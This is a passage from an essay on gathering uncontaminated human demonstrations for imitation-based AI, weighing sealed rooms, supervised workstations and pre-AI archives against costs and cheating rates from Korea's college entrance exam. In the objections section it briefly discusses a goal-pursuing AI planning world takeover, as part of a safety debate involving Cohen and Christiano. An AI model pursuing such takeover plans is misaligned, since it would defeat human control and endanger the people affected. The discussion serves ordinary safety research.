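| Screened task inputs | AI-written questions and documents | Control over whatever the demonstrator consults |
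| Records from before AI tools were common | AI-written text of any kind | Isolation from other people, recent knowledge and often consent |

A supervised workstation is roughly like an exam hall. For the November 2026 CSAT, Korea used about 75,000 proctors and 8,400 extra staff for 551,864 registered candidates, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Over 550,000 students sit for college entrance exam under tighter anticheating measures*. That is one staff member for every six or seven candidates. If one supervisor watches six workers, the cost of supervision in the million-word budget falls from 42.5 million won to about 7 million won.

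Despite the exam's precautions, officials detected 111 cases of cheating with electronic devices, 54 of them by sending an emergency alert that sounds even on a silenced phone (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Pencils down, worries up*). That is about one candidate in 5,000, counting only those who were caught. The extra precautions cost 4.8 billion won, or about 8,700 won a candidate, yet a teacher who supervised the exam said in Segye Ilbo's *[단독] 수능 감독에 48억 추가… 사회적 비용 더 늘었다* that smart glasses were practically impossible to detect. Candidates have far more reason to cheat than paid demonstrators do, but the undisclosed AI use among crowd workers suggests that paid people need watching too.

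Watching demonstrators at home through a webcam would be cheaper still, but it doesn't seem to prevent cheating. Times Higher Education's *Mass cheating case exposes South Korea's assessment crisis* reports that after one webcam-supervised exam at a Korean university, 211 of the 387 students who answered an online poll said they had cheated.

Screening the inputs takes little effort and is worth doing in any case. But it guarantees almost nothing about the answers by itself, because a worker can still give a clean question to a chatbot.

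Old records are the best value of the three options. A consulting firm with reports from 2010 to 2021 already has millions of words by experts who had no modern chatbot to consult. Those experts read the news and talked to colleagues, but hardly any of the outside actors who influenced them were AI systems. The main drawbacks are that the archive lacks the sentences they deleted and the plans they abandoned, and that the experts never agreed to let anyone imitate them. The imitator also can't go back to the person who wrote a report in 2015 without getting answers from someone who has since used chatbots for several years.

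For most projects, it is probably sensible to take most of the data from old records and collect new material at supervised workstations. A full sealed room makes sense when a single hint from outside could matter, or when researchers want to test how much outside information the cheaper methods let in.

### Why developers might not bother

The most common objection to safety measures of this sort is that competitors won't use them. A developer who doesn't isolate its demonstrators gets more text for the same money, written by people who could look things up. A developer who uses reinforcement learning may not need demonstrations at all.

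Isolation makes the imitator less capable, because it copies a person who is working without colleagues or current information. In 2019 Christiano complained that anyone who relied on BoMAI in a complicated world would soon fall behind the people around them who had less restricted AI advisers, and the same worry applies to a sealed-room imitator. This loss of capability is more serious than the price, which is the weakest part of the objection because a few hundred thousand dollars is little for a company that trains large models.

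Another critic told Cohen that year that an imitator has to model people in full detail, including their odd habits and mistakes, whatever its job is, while a goal-pursuing system can ignore whatever doesn't help it reach its goal. The critic concluded that dangerous goal-pursuing systems could arrive before imitators good enough to help against them. Cohen agreed that for some tasks, reaching human-level performance is easier than modeling a human. But he argued that an imitator needs to predict only a few people in the situations they actually meet, while a system planning to take over the world would have to predict how large numbers of people would respond to many possible plans.

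Cohen's reply is reasonable about the takeover case, but it doesn't help a developer choosing how to build a product. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of programming and mathematics, reinforcement learning will usually be the better commercial choice, because it can use millions of attempts without a human typing them. The objection is weaker for advice about a reservoir or a hospital ward, where no program can check the answer. A customer there may want to know what a careful person would say, and would have reason to pay for evidence that the person's answer didn't come from a chatbot.

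Korea pays for isolation every year because a leaked exam would be a national scandal and the agency would take the blame. An AI developer usually faces no such penalty if its training data contains text from a competitor's chatbot, so voluntary sealing will probably stay rare unless customers or regulators ask for it. Even in Korea, the education ministry responded to the failed English exam partly by planning an AI system to predict how hard questions are, which it plans to try in the mock exams for 2028.
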